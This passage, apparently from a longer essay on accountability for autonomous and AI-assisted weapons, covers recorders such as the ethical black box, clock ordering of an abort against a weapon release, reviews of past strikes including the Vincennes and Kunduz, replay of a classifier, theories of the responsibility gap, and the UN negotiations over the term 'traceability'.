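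Investigators cannot interview software, so in 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box" that records their decisions along with other data. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. The box receives data from the robot but sends nothing back, so it cannot disturb the robot's operation. It can store camera frames, typed commands, Wi-Fi signal strength, each motor's commanded and actual positions, and a code for each decision with the reason for it.

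The draft would need changes before an army could use it. The decision, its reason and all the sensor readings are optional, so a record containing little more than the robot's time and a checksum would comply. The checksum is not cryptographic, so it detects accidental damage but not forgery. The draft specifies a 64-bit checksum but reserves only eight hexadecimal characters for it, which hold 32 bits. When the memory is full, the newest record replaces the oldest. That works for a robot that stops after an accident, but a drone that flew on for three hours after hitting the truck might overwrite its records of the attack. A military version could protect the records from the minutes around every weapon release against overwriting.

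A recorder also has to be useful to the people who read its data. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers staged an accident with a powered suit. To find out what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again, other volunteers interviewed the injured person and the witnesses and compared their accounts with the black box data. An army could rehearse its reviews in the same way and discover which fields its logs lack before it has to investigate a real attack.

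IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups of people, including accident investigators. For a secret weapon, an army could therefore require a high level for investigators and a low one for the general public. The standard provides a way to specify and test how much an investigator can learn, while the black box draft lists specific fields and formats. Neither replaces the crash protection that aviation has developed for its recorders.

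### Which came first

The drone's log puts the release at 14:02:12.0 and the arrival of the abort at 14:02:12.4. Both times come from the drone's own clock, so the abort arrived after the release even if that clock was an hour wrong. It is harder to establish whether the operator sent the abort before the release, because the sending time, 14:02:11.5, comes from the station's clock. Let *θ* be the amount by which the drone's clock is ahead of the station's. By the drone's clock, the operator sent the abort at

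14:02:11.5 + *θ*

This is earlier than the release only if *θ* is less than 0.5 seconds. If the clocks may disagree by more than that, the two times do not show which event came first.

Computers usually estimate *θ* by exchanging messages. The station sends a request at *T₁* by its own clock. The drone receives it at *T₂* and answers at *T₃*, both by the drone's clock, and the answer reaches the station at *T₄*. Then

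*θ* ≈ ((*T₂* − *T₁*) + (*T₃* − *T₄*)) / 2

*round trip* = (*T₄* − *T₁*) − (*T₃* − *T₂*)

The estimate is exact if both directions take equally long. At worst, one direction takes all the time and the estimate is wrong by half the round-trip time.

Suppose the station and the drone made one exchange over the tactical radio just before the attack, and the four times were 0.00, 0.55, 0.56 and 0.91 seconds past 14:01. The estimate is *θ* = 0.10 seconds and the round trip is 0.90 seconds, so the true offset lies between −0.35 and 0.55 seconds. By the drone's clock, the operator sent the abort between 14:02:11.15 and 14:02:12.05. The release falls just inside that range, so either could have come first. An enemy who delays messages in one direction can distort the estimate, but the delay also lengthens the round trip, which widens the stated margin of error.

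Setting the clocks over Wi-Fi before take-off is far more precise. With the 5.5-millisecond round trip that Rebolo and colleagues measured, the error is less than 3 milliseconds. The clocks then drift apart. An ordinary quartz clock may gain or lose 20 parts per million, or 72 milliseconds an hour, so two drifting in opposite directions could differ by half a second after about three and a half hours. Two clocks like the one Longo and colleagues specify for their ship recorder would stay well within half a second of each other on any drone flight, but could differ by 0.52 seconds after a month at sea.

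The radio's delay separately limits how late the abort could have been sent. If no message can cross the link in less than 0.4 seconds, an abort that arrived at 14:02:12.4 on the drone's clock must have left by 14:02:12.0 on that clock, whatever the station's clock showed. A 0.4-second minimum is plausible because the tactical radio's one-way delay averages just under half a second. But a reviewer would need the minimum delay rather than the average, and could estimate it only from a good record of link quality.

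Reviewers can order some events without a clock. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed how to order events on different machines from the order of events on each machine and the fact that a message is sent before it is received. The drone received the approval before it released its weapon, so the station must have sent the approval before the release. No chain of messages connects the sending of the abort with the release, so this method cannot order them. Lamport called such events concurrent. The recorder by Bindschaedler and colleagues can mark concurrent events so that readers don't infer cause and effect from the order in which the recorder received them.

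The station could add evidence by including in every command the number of the latest status report it had received from the drone. An abort containing the number of a report that the drone sent after the release would show that the operator acted too late. An older number would not prove that the operator acted in time, because newer reports might still have been on their way.

### The Vincennes: tapes against memory

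On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing 290 people. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first described the aircraft as diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

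The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its radar and weapon data on magnetic tape. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the tapes to build a timeline of the 7 minutes and 8 seconds between detection and impact. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet. Several members of the crew remembered it at about 7,800 feet and descending, and one told investigators they had remembered the number ever since. The tapes show that altitude only after the missiles had hit, when the airliner was falling.

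This established what the aircraft did, but not why trained operators reported a descent when their readouts showed a climb. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist joined the investigation to study that question. One explanation was "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that an attack is under way misperceive evidence that does not fit.

The tapes also lacked some of the data the reviewers most needed. They contained the button presses of many console operators, but investigators could not extract data from the display system that served the captain and two senior officers, so nobody could determine what those three had selected on their consoles. Their large screens could not show altitude in real time, so the captain relied on others to call it out.

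Even with an agreed timeline, senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crowe doubted that this one piece of information was decisive. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". A recorder could not have settled the disagreement, because the answer depends on what the captain would have done without the report.

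The tapes stayed aboard the ship under investigation for two days before a courier carried them to a Navy laboratory on 5 July, and the laboratory signed for them the next day. A hash sent off the ship on 3 July would have let investigators check whether the tapes had changed since then. It would have made little difference to the finding on altitude, because the tapes showed a climb, which contradicted the Navy's own first account and matched what the crew of a nearby frigate, the Sides, remembered.

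Tamper evidence might have mattered more for the ship's position. When the crew radioed warnings to the airliner, they said the ship was in international waters, but in 1992 Crowe acknowledged that it had been in Iranian waters when it fired. If an outside witness had held a hash of the navigation log, Iran could have demanded the log and checked that it was the original, though the Navy could still have refused to hand it over.

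### Uruzgan, Kunduz and Kabul: what the crews said and saw

Later investigators had recorded conversations and video as well as instrument data. On 21 February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, after a Predator drone crew in Nevada had followed them for hours. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US military's inquiry, found that the attack had killed as many as 23 civilians. He blamed the drone crew's inaccurate and unprofessional reporting, among other failures.

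A transcript of the crew's conversation, later made public, records discussion that a log of commands would not have contained. In it, image analysts in Florida report possible children, the crew doubts them, and the description shifts towards adolescents. The crew was much more willing to believe that it had seen rifles.

The reviewers could not tell from the transcript what the ground commander, who approved the attack, pictured on hearing these reports. They also could not determine anyone's age with certainty from the video. Tamper evidence would have added little, since the recorded words were unfavorable to the people who spoke them. A shared timeline of the video, the radio calls and the typed messages would have been more useful, because the reviewers had to work out what each person knew at each moment.

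The attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015 shows how a failed link can affect both an attack and the evidence of it. A US AC-130 gunship was supporting Afghan forces who planned to seize a government compound, but it fired 211 rounds at the hospital, which was run by Doctors Without Borders, instead. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* gives the official count as 30 dead and reports that the charity later raised its own count to 42.

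U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) states that the aircraft that struck the hospital took off 69 minutes early without maps of protected sites. An officer emailed the hospital's location to the crew at 18:47, but the aircraft's communications system failed and the message never arrived. The sending headquarters did not check whether the crew had received it. Its outbox correctly showed the email as sent, so a reviewer with only that record would have concluded that someone had warned the crew.

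The published report blacks out many details of the failed system. Spokane Public Radio (2015) reported that the aircraft could not transmit video, email or electronic messages. The Bangor Daily News (2016) reported that the failure also cut off the video feed to the soldier guiding the aircraft from the ground. That soldier could not see either building directly, so the crew and the ground force had to agree on a target by voice.

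The aircraft's recorder captured how that went wrong. The ground force gave the right coordinates, but the crew was in a distant orbit and its camera pointed at an empty field. The crew instead chose a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. Later, from directly overhead, the camera operator entered the coordinates again and found the correct building. The operator told the rest of the crew and asked to be sure before anyone declared people hostile. The navigator replied "Copy" but never told the ground force about the second building. The crew then matched the hospital to a vague description that mentioned an arched gate.

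The recording showed that the crew had the right target on its screen and then lost it. The ground force's part was less clear from the recording. Afghan troops described the building through an interpreter to the US commander, who passed the description to the soldier on the radio, and the aircraft's recorder could capture only what that soldier told the crew. The commander later told investigators that the main concern had been self-defence, but the soldier had talked over the radio about "softening" the target. When the report came out, Doctors Without Borders asked what description the Afghan forces had given and how it had matched the hospital.

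The transcript attributed a garbled radio call, made less than a minute before the first shot, to the wrong speaker. The investigators corrected the error by listening to the audio again. A perfectly protected transcript would have preserved the mistake, so reviewers need the original audio as well as the text, just as they need the raw image as well as the label.

Tamper evidence would probably not have changed the findings of the Kunduz investigation, but it could have helped outsiders check the published version, which omits most of the exact times before the attack. If the recorder had hashed every field separately, the military could have blacked out some fields and still proved that the rest were original. Outsiders would still have had to trust that the military removed those fields to protect secrets and not to avoid embarrassment.

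At 02:19, callers began reporting that the hospital was under fire. The firing stopped at 02:38. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan traced what happened in those 19 minutes across several headquarters, none of which had all the information. A review of the invented engagement should likewise look for warnings that never reached the operator, because the fatal delay may have begun before anyone pressed the abort button.

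On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Operators had followed a white car for about eight hours because they believed it carried explosives for the Islamic State. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, later reviewed the video and reported that it showed a child near the target about two minutes before the launch. He stressed that the child was not obvious and that a viewer had to be looking for one.

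The video showed that a child was visible, but not whether the operators should have noticed. A reviewer who knows that children died looks for children, and can pause and rewind. A fairer test would be to show the clip once, at normal speed and mixed in with others, to analysts who don't know the outcome. If most of them missed the child, the fault would lie more with the procedure than with the people on duty.

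The military defended the strike for more than two weeks on the basis of unaltered video that its analysts had misread. New York Times reporters helped overturn that account with security camera footage from the driver's workplace, which showed people loading water containers into the car. A hash would have protected the drone's video, but correcting the interpretation required a second source that the military did not control.

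### Replaying the classifier

A reviewer can restore software to its earlier state and run it again on the same evidence, which was impossible with the crews in these cases. The reviewer checks the hash of a copy of the drone's classifier, then runs the copy on the stored picture of the truck. If it again gives "military truck" a score of 0.62, the recorded label fits the recorded picture and model, so it is unlikely that someone invented the label afterwards.

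The result does not explain the label, because a neural network computes its scores from millions of numbers learned in training, and few of them correspond to anything a person could name. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposed that the ethical black box record the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", the part that checks actions against moral rules, so that an investigator could discover exactly why the robot decided wrongly. This is realistic if the governor applies written rules, since the record can include the rule that permitted the attack and the facts that satisfied it. But nobody could interpret a complete record of a neural network's internal numbers.

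Experiments can partly explain why the classifier chose a label. The reviewer might edit the canvas cover out of the picture and find that the label changes to "civilian truck", which would show that the cover mattered in this picture. Testing whether the classifier generally mistakes covered trucks for military ones would take hundreds of other pictures. That finding would be more useful than an explanation of the single case, because it would show the army what to fix.

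The software's own explanation of a decision is less reliable. Some AI systems can write one, but it may not match the computation that led to the decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave such reasoning out of their recorder, partly because it varies between models and versions, and store only the action that the model proposed. A written explanation could still be worth keeping for investigators if the operator saw it, because it would then have helped persuade the operator.

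Exact replay also fails easily. Drones often store compressed video, but the classifier works on the original pixels. A classifier that follows objects over time also depends on earlier frames, so the reviewer needs either all of them or a copy of the program's memory. Under heavy load the drone may have skipped frames, and the log has to show which ones. If the software uses random numbers, the reviewer needs their starting value. If it keeps learning during the flight, a hash taken before take-off does not identify the model that was running at 14:02.

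Even identical inputs can give slightly different results. Computers round after each step, so the order of an addition matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Graphics processors split long sums among many small units, and the order of addition can vary between chips, software libraries or even runs. The resulting differences in the total are usually tiny. They would not reverse a result of 0.62 against 0.35, but they could decide a near tie or affect whether a score exactly at the threshold leads the system to propose a target.

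A replay that returns 0.6199 instead of 0.62 is not a sign of tampering, but a score of 0.2 would be a reason to suspect that the picture, model or settings differed from those the drone used. The army should measure the normal variation during testing, before anyone disputes an attack.

### False data in an authentic log

A replay can succeed even when the recorded inputs were wrong. Suppose an enemy had broadcast false satellite signals that shifted the drone's calculated position by two kilometres, so that a truck outside the commander's search area seemed to be inside it. The drone would have stored the false position with a valid tag, and witnesses would have signed a root that covered it. The log would be authentic and would accurately show what the receiver had calculated, but it would make the drone's attack appear to have stayed within the commander's order.

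Sensors can mislead in this way without enemy interference. Aboard the Vincennes, an operator saw a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigation found that the airliner had sent only a civilian code. The operator had left the instrument aimed at the airport where the airliner took off. Military aircraft also used that airport, and the instrument may have picked up a code from one of them. If so, the code was genuine but came from a different aircraft. A log that stored only "F-14 code received" would have supported the crew's mistake, but also storing where the instrument was aimed could have exposed it.

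Longo and colleagues designed their ship recorder with deliberate deception in mind. In one of their examples, a ship lost its GPS signal in the Red Sea, continued on an estimated position, and ran onto a coral reef at 11.3 knots, more than 40 nautical miles from where its electronic chart placed it. Only tracking data from outside the ship revealed its true location. The ship's own records contained symptoms of the lost signal, but an investigator can hardly tell from those alone whether the cause was jamming or a faulty receiver.

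Their recorder keeps the raw radio signal as well as what the instruments displayed, so an expert can check the signal for signs of interference that the receiver discarded when it calculated a position. The expert can also play the recording into real equipment. In the invented engagement, a reviewer could play it into an identical receiver in a shielded room and see whether that receiver calculates the same false position. If it does, the signal caused the error. If it doesn't, the most likely cause is a fault in the drone's own receiver. Wherever the recorder lost data, the method inserts a silent gap of the same length so that the rest of the recording keeps its original timing.

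In their tests, recording three GPS bands together took 59 megabytes a second, or about 212 gigabytes an hour. The main civilian band alone would take about 5 megabytes a second, or 18 gigabytes an hour, which a small memory card can hold. A drone could keep only the last ten minutes of the recording and save them permanently whenever it released a weapon. That would suit a short attack, but it might miss a deception that began an hour earlier and gradually shifted the drone's calculated position.

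An easier check is to compare sensors that an enemy would have to deceive in different ways. The drone's camera recorded the road at the moment the receiver calculated the position. If the bends and buildings in the picture do not match the map at that position, at least one of the two records is wrong. The reviewer can detect this from an ordinary log years after the attack.

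## Accountability: what records establish about responsibility

Suppose the reviewer of the invented engagement finds that the logs are intact, that the clocks agree closely enough to show the abort came before the release, and that the classifier, rerun on the stored picture, again gives "military truck". The reviewer then knows what happened and in what order, but still has to work out who, if anyone, should answer for it.

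### Four meanings of "responsible"

A person can be responsible for an outcome in several senses, and a log helps establish some of them much more than others.

- *Traceability* lets an investigator follow an outcome back through records to the decisions and components that produced it.
- *Causal responsibility* belongs to anyone without whose act or omission the outcome would not have happened.
- *Legal liability* exists when the law attaches a consequence, such as punishment or compensation, to what someone did.
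- *Accountability* means having to answer for it to someone able to impose consequences.

Records may show that a mechanic charged the drone's battery. The attack could not have happened without that work, but the mechanic is not liable for the attack. An officer may be liable for a crime and never have to account for it because no prosecutor opens a case.

Governments do not use "traceable" and "accountable" consistently. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the British delegate to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons took "traceable" in September 2026 to mean that a system's life cycle, data and decision logic can be reconstructed. The delegate said the word generally does not mean tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. In a United Nations transcript of a later session, the American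 delegate described a debate over "accountable", which some delegations treat as a synonym for "responsible" and others reserve for holding people to account after a violation.

| | Do records lead to them? | Did they help cause the attack? | Could they be liable? | To whom would they answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes, if each approval needs a personal card | Yes, by approving the target | For a war crime, only with intent or knowledge | Superiors or a military court |
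| Commander | Yes, through the signed tasking order | Yes, by sending this drone to search this road | Possibly, if the commander knew of a serious flaw | Superiors, a military court or an international one |
| Developer | Partly, through the hash of the software | Yes, if the label persuaded the operator | Rarely under criminal law | Mainly the army, as the customer |
| State | Yes, if the drone is shown to be its own | Yes, through all of them | Yes, if the attack broke international law | Other states, and courts with jurisdiction over it |

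The operator is the easiest person to trace but may well not be liable. An operator who honestly took the truck for a military one did not intend to attack a civilian vehicle. The abort suggests that the operator did not want to hit civilians, but it is evidence only of what the operator thought 1.5 seconds after the approval. If the operator approved without looking properly, the case depends on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Lawyers still disagree about that, according to *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. An army can still discipline an operator for carelessness that is not a crime.

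Developers are harder to hold responsible. The hash shows which version of the classifier was running, but not who chose or labelled the training pictures. Bo and colleagues point out that several teams may have built the system at different times and for different purposes, and that commanders may change its settings afterwards. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, covers people who assist a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, which would not describe an engineer who made an honest mistake. War crimes must also be connected to an armed conflict, and an engineer may have finished the work years before the war began.

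### The responsibility gap

In the invented engagement a person selected the target. If the drone's software had selected the truck by itself, it might be impossible to find anyone who deserved the blame. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), an article about machines that learn. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can influence it.
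2. A machine that learns in use comes to follow rules that its maker did not write and its operator cannot inspect.
3. For some of its actions, neither the maker nor the operator has enough knowledge or control.
4. Nobody else is better placed, so nobody is responsible for those actions.

Robert Sparrow turned a similar thought into a case against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007):

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
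2. If an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, the candidates are its programmers, the commander who sent it and the machine.
3. Blaming the programmers is unfair if they could not predict the weapon's choice, particularly if they had warned the army about its limits.
4. Blaming the commander is unfair because the commander did not control the choice of target.
5. Blaming the machine is pointless because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
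6. Using such weapons is therefore wrong.

Sparrow had in mind weapons far more independent than a drone that recognises trucks. Matthias's argument applies less well to systems that don't learn during use. An army can freeze a classifier before the mission so that it learns nothing in flight, and some state representatives told Bo and colleagues that their countries would never deploy weapons that keep learning. But a frozen classifier can still fail on a picture unlike any its makers tested, so freezing it only narrows the responsibility gap.

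A log can weaken claims that people didn't know about a flaw. Suppose it contains a test report showing that the classifier often mistakes covered civilian trucks for military ones, and an entry recording that the commander opened the report at 09:10 on the morning of the attack. The commander can no longer credibly claim not to have known about the flaw. If the programmers knew about it and left it out of the report, their own records may show that too. Dated and tamper-evident entries matter because knowledge counts only if the person had it before the attack, and a warning is otherwise easy to backdate.

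The log cannot establish whether anyone could have foreseen the system's particular choice. That depends on which tests a careful developer would have run and what those tests would have revealed, but a log contains only the tests that somebody did run. A replay after the attack may show that the classifier fails on covered trucks, but investigators know to try covered trucks because the system has just hit one. Bo and colleagues treat foreseeability as a condition of criminal guilt and urge states to work out in advance which kinds of accident people could and should foresee.

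How much this limit matters depends on what a person has to foresee. If a classifier wrongly proposes a civilian vehicle in 2% of attacks and a commander orders 50 attacks, the chance of at least one such error is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Anyone who knew the 2% figure could have predicted that some civilian vehicle would probably be hit, though not that it would be this truck. Morally, this seems a good answer to much of Sparrow's argument, because we hold people responsible for risks they knowingly impose on others. It is a weaker answer in criminal law, where accepting a known risk may not amount to intent. It does not help when the failure is new and nobody had an error rate to consult.

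### The commander and the state

Lawyers often answer the gap argument with command responsibility. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a lower standard than the intent or knowledge normally required of a person who commits the crime directly.

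The doctrine is difficult to apply here because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime. If the operator made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. If the software selected the truck, the weapon would have to count as the subordinate. Some writers accept that comparison. Others reply that a crime requires a guilty mind, which a weapon does not have, and that the UN group has warned against treating such weapons as if they were human.

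The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) first describes command responsibility as failing when applied to autonomous weapons, but later recommends it as a key mechanism for commanders who deploy a system with foreseeable, serious defects. The later passage is more convincing if the wrongful act is the commander's own decision to deploy, because then the weapon need not be anyone's subordinate. But that is ordinary direct responsibility, and the prosecutor loses the lower standard that made command responsibility attractive.

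Where the doctrine does apply, records can be decisive. Some of the writers Bo and colleagues discuss would consider a commander's control effective if the commander can monitor the weapon in real time and abort its attack. In the invented engagement, the abort arrived too late, so the commander did not actually have this control during the last part of the attack. Others argue that commanders have a duty to keep up with the technology and may be negligent if they know of a more accurate software update and do not install it. A maintenance log would show how long the update had been available but not installed.

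A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations, even if no individual is found guilty. The Lieber Institute post argues that unpredictable behaviour makes it difficult to attribute an attack to the state, but that seems doubtful when the state's own armed forces decided to launch the weapon, even if they did not choose the truck it hit. Breach is harder to establish, because an army does not break the law every time it hits a civilian truck, and Bo and colleagues report continuing disputes over when unintended harm counts as a violation. A log could help by showing what the army did to verify the target and whether it called off the attack once the mistake became apparent.

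A successful claim against the state would answer only part of Sparrow's argument. The owner's family might receive compensation, but no person would have been held responsible for the driver's death. The claim may also fail, because the law of state immunity generally stops one country's courts from judging another country's military acts.

### Blaming the nearest person

Good records could also lead investigators to blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Clare Elish, describes this danger. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a system they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when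 the speed readings became unreliable, and the pilots, who were used to flying with automation, lost control of the aircraft. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the design that had left them poorly prepared.

The logs of the invented engagement can be read the same way. They record the operator's identity, the time of approval to a tenth of a second, and perhaps video of the operator's hands. They do not record the purchase of a slow radio or a designer's decision to display only the winning label. The only record of a manager's decision to assign one operator to four drones may be a staffing table in another office. Someone who reads the log backwards from the release reaches the operator first and may look no further.

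Deleting the operator's entries would not help, because the operator's best defence is in the same log, which shows that the console hid a close score and that the operator tried to stop the attack in time. The better remedy is to keep equally good records of earlier decisions, including test results, display designs, known faults, staffing and the radio's acceptance tests. The British understanding of traceability is useful here because it covers a system's whole life cycle, but the records would also need to name who made each decision. Otherwise, investigators could reconstruct the software's history without learning who approved it.

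The type of inquiry also affects what it finds. A criminal investigation is meant to establish whether a particular person committed a crime, and may end once investigators conclude that the person did not. Bo and colleagues note that administrative investigations, which Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States all use, can also identify systemic problems and misconduct that falls short of a serious violation. In the truck case, an administrative investigation would be more likely to examine the display and the radio.

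### Keeping and opening the log

A record can support accountability only if it survives and the right people can read it. The unit that carried out the attack is a poor custodian because its members may be under suspicion. A military inspector outside the chain of command would be better, and a civilian court or an ally better still, but each step away from the unit exposes more secrets. As a compromise, the glass-box scheme has the state keep the data and an outside body keep the hashes.

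Whoever holds the log has to document who handed it over, who received it, when, and what its hash was at each transfer. Investigators call this record the chain of custody. Without it, a matching hash shows that the file has not changed since someone first computed the hash, but not that the file came from a particular drone.

How long to keep a log is partly a legal question. The Rome Statute sets no time limit for prosecuting war crimes, and families may learn only years later which country's drone killed their relatives. Limited storage is a weak reason to delete records early. Even with raw GPS recordings like those of Longo and colleagues, the last ten minutes before an attack take about 35 gigabytes, so the records of a thousand attacks would fit on a few large hard drives. An army could keep the records of every weapon release for decades and delete those of uneventful flights much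 sooner. If it receives a complaint, it should keep all remaining records from the day in question, because a flight that looked uneventful may turn out to matter. It must also keep the keys as long as the log, since an encrypted log is useless without its key.

Deciding who may open the log is harder because the secrecy is often justified. The stored picture would show how well the camera sees at a given height. The classifier's scores would help an enemy learn how to disguise a tank, and the tasking order might reveal an informant. The army could require two of three keyholders, such as the army, a judge and an inspector, to agree before anyone decrypts the log, and could record each opening. Neither measure helps if all the keyholders answer to the same minister.

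Courts have ways to use secret evidence, including closed hearings, judges with security clearance, and summaries in place of originals. Each disadvantages the person on trial, who needs the evidence to prepare a defence. In 2008 the International Criminal Court suspended the trial of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga for several months because prosecutors had obtained documents on condition of confidentiality and could not show them to the defence. An operator on trial for the attack on the truck would need the classifier's scores, which the army would be especially reluctant to release.

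States can be even more reluctant to disclose information outside court. Before the UN group adopted its report in September 2026, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. According to the Lieber Institute post, victims may find it nearly impossible to obtain the evidence they need if the system's design and training data are classified.

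A court that cannot compel a state to produce evidence may draw conclusions from the state's refusal, but it does not have to. In the Corfu Channel case (1949), the United Kingdom withheld naval orders from the International Court of Justice on grounds of secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion against it from the refusal. The court also allowed the United Kingdom to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence about the mines that had damaged its ships, because Albania alone controlled the waters where they lay. A victim's government could argue by analogy for the same latitude when its opponent alone controls the log.

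*Admission in court* may require less than engineers expect. The International Criminal Court weighs how much an item proves against any unfairness it might cause, and has no fixed list of technical conditions. Since 2017, Rule 902(14) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence has let a qualified person certify a copy of digital data, typically by comparing hashes, without first having to testify. The certificate shows that the copy matches the original, but not that the recorder was working, that its clock was right, or that the truck on the screen was the one on the road.

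For those points the court needs a witness who can explain the recorder, its test results, the chain of custody, and a list of everyone who held the keys. The defence's own expert needs a chance to examine them. A simple log that an expert can explain in an hour may persuade a court more readily than an elaborate one whose design is secret.

### A state that will not investigate

A sceptic can object that tamper-evident logs and authenticated command links mainly benefit the state that owns them. Bo and colleagues found no universal guidelines for investigating possible violations of the laws of war. States largely decide for themselves which evidence to gather and how to assess it. They have no duty to share the details and rarely do. If the state in the invented engagement does not want to know who killed the driver, having a perfect log will not make it investigate.

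The log may even make matters worse. Encryption and access records protect evidence from intruders, but they also stop an uneasy officer from leaking the video to a journalist, or identify that officer afterwards. Some abuses have come to light only because records were kept carelessly. The objection is therefore largely right about a log that only the state can check.

Hashes held by outsiders weaken the objection somewhat, because the state can't deny that a record exists or replace it with a more favorable one. They also make leaks more useful, because if an officer smuggles out the complete record, anyone with the deposited hash can confirm that it is genuine, and the state can't dismiss it as a fake.

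A sealed record can also outlast the government that sealed it. A new government, a parliamentary inquiry or an ally that supplied the drone may want the truth even if the original ministers did not. The Geneva Conventions also require states to search for people accused of the gravest violations, whatever their nationality, and either try them or hand them over, and the UN can set up fact-finding missions. Outside investigators seldom get the log, but they can collect wreckage, testimony and film, then challenge the state to release its own record if it disputes their findings.

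Tamper-evident logs and authenticated command links do not create accountability by themselves. If nobody can impose a consequence on the state, a good log can at most make the state's refusal to answer harder to excuse.

### National and NATO rules

National rules require traceable technology more clearly than they require records of attacks. The January 2023 text of US Directive 3000.09 requires the people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. It also applies the Pentagon's AI principles to these weapons. One of them, traceability, requires relevant personnel to understand the technology sufficiently, with the help of auditable methods, data sources and design documents. This helps the engineers and testers who must judge the classifier before use. The directive does not specify which events a weapon must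 record during an attack or how long the records must be kept.

The UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI, which call for clearly established human responsibility and defined means of human control throughout a system's life. It also provides for Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee how their parts of the ministry apply those principles. In the invented engagement, this would help with the moral crumple zone because an inquiry could question one of these officers about the classifier, as well as questioning the operator.

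NATO's 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, pairs traceability with explainability in one of its six principles of responsible use. Allies commit to making AI applications "appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through review procedures at NATO or national level. A separate principle calls for clear human responsibility. These commitments are political, so a victim could not enforce them in court. Each ally can also interpret "appropriately" for itself, and so decide how much an investigator should be able to learn.

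All three sets of rules are written mainly for people inside the alliance or the ministry. An army could comply with them fully without showing the log of the attack on the truck to anyone outside.

### Traceability in the UN talks

The talks in Geneva could have produced something broader, but they take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The expert group's draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS rolling text, provided that states "should" ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated in a timely manner and "must" have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may break the laws of war. The draft did not require states to keep logs. Without logs, an internal investigation might have little to examine, and nobody could check whether a deactivation was timely.

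Traceability itself went in and out of the text during the following months.

| Text | Reference to traceability |
|---|---|
| Draft of December 2025 | None |
| Draft of July 2026 | Included, with predictability, reliability and explainability |
| Draft of 3 September 2026 | Kept, but explainability removed |
| Final report of 4 September 2026 | Removed |

Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants at a January meeting complained that traceability language the group had previously agreed on was missing. The July draft restored it. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross listed the traceability paragraph among those that states had to retain.

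The dispute peaked in the last week. Israel objected to "traceable" in particular because both the standard and its connection to the laws of war were unclear. The United States preferred to delete the whole subparagraph but was willing to keep working on the wording. Pakistan replied that it could not see how states could ensure accountability without traceability, and several other states also wanted to keep the term. The American position was less inconsistent with Directive 3000.09 than it looks, because a government can accept a loosely worded principle for its own engineers and still resist the same word in a text that might become international law.

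Nottingham University suggested defining the disputed word "traceability" as recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Utrecht University, speaking also for an Asia-Pacific law institute, proposed that the paragraph on internal investigations say states "should retain records such as operational logs" in enough detail to recount and review how the weapon functioned. The United Nations transcript shows that the aim was to keep the idea even if the word was removed.

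The final report contains no reference to traceability, predictability, reliability or explainability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. The British delegate noticed that the paragraph on internal mechanisms in the 3 September draft had lost the words about investigation and reporting, so it no longer stated what the mechanisms were for. In the same session, Russia wanted to replace "must" with "are encouraged to", and the United States proposed "need to", arguing that no such legal duty exists today.

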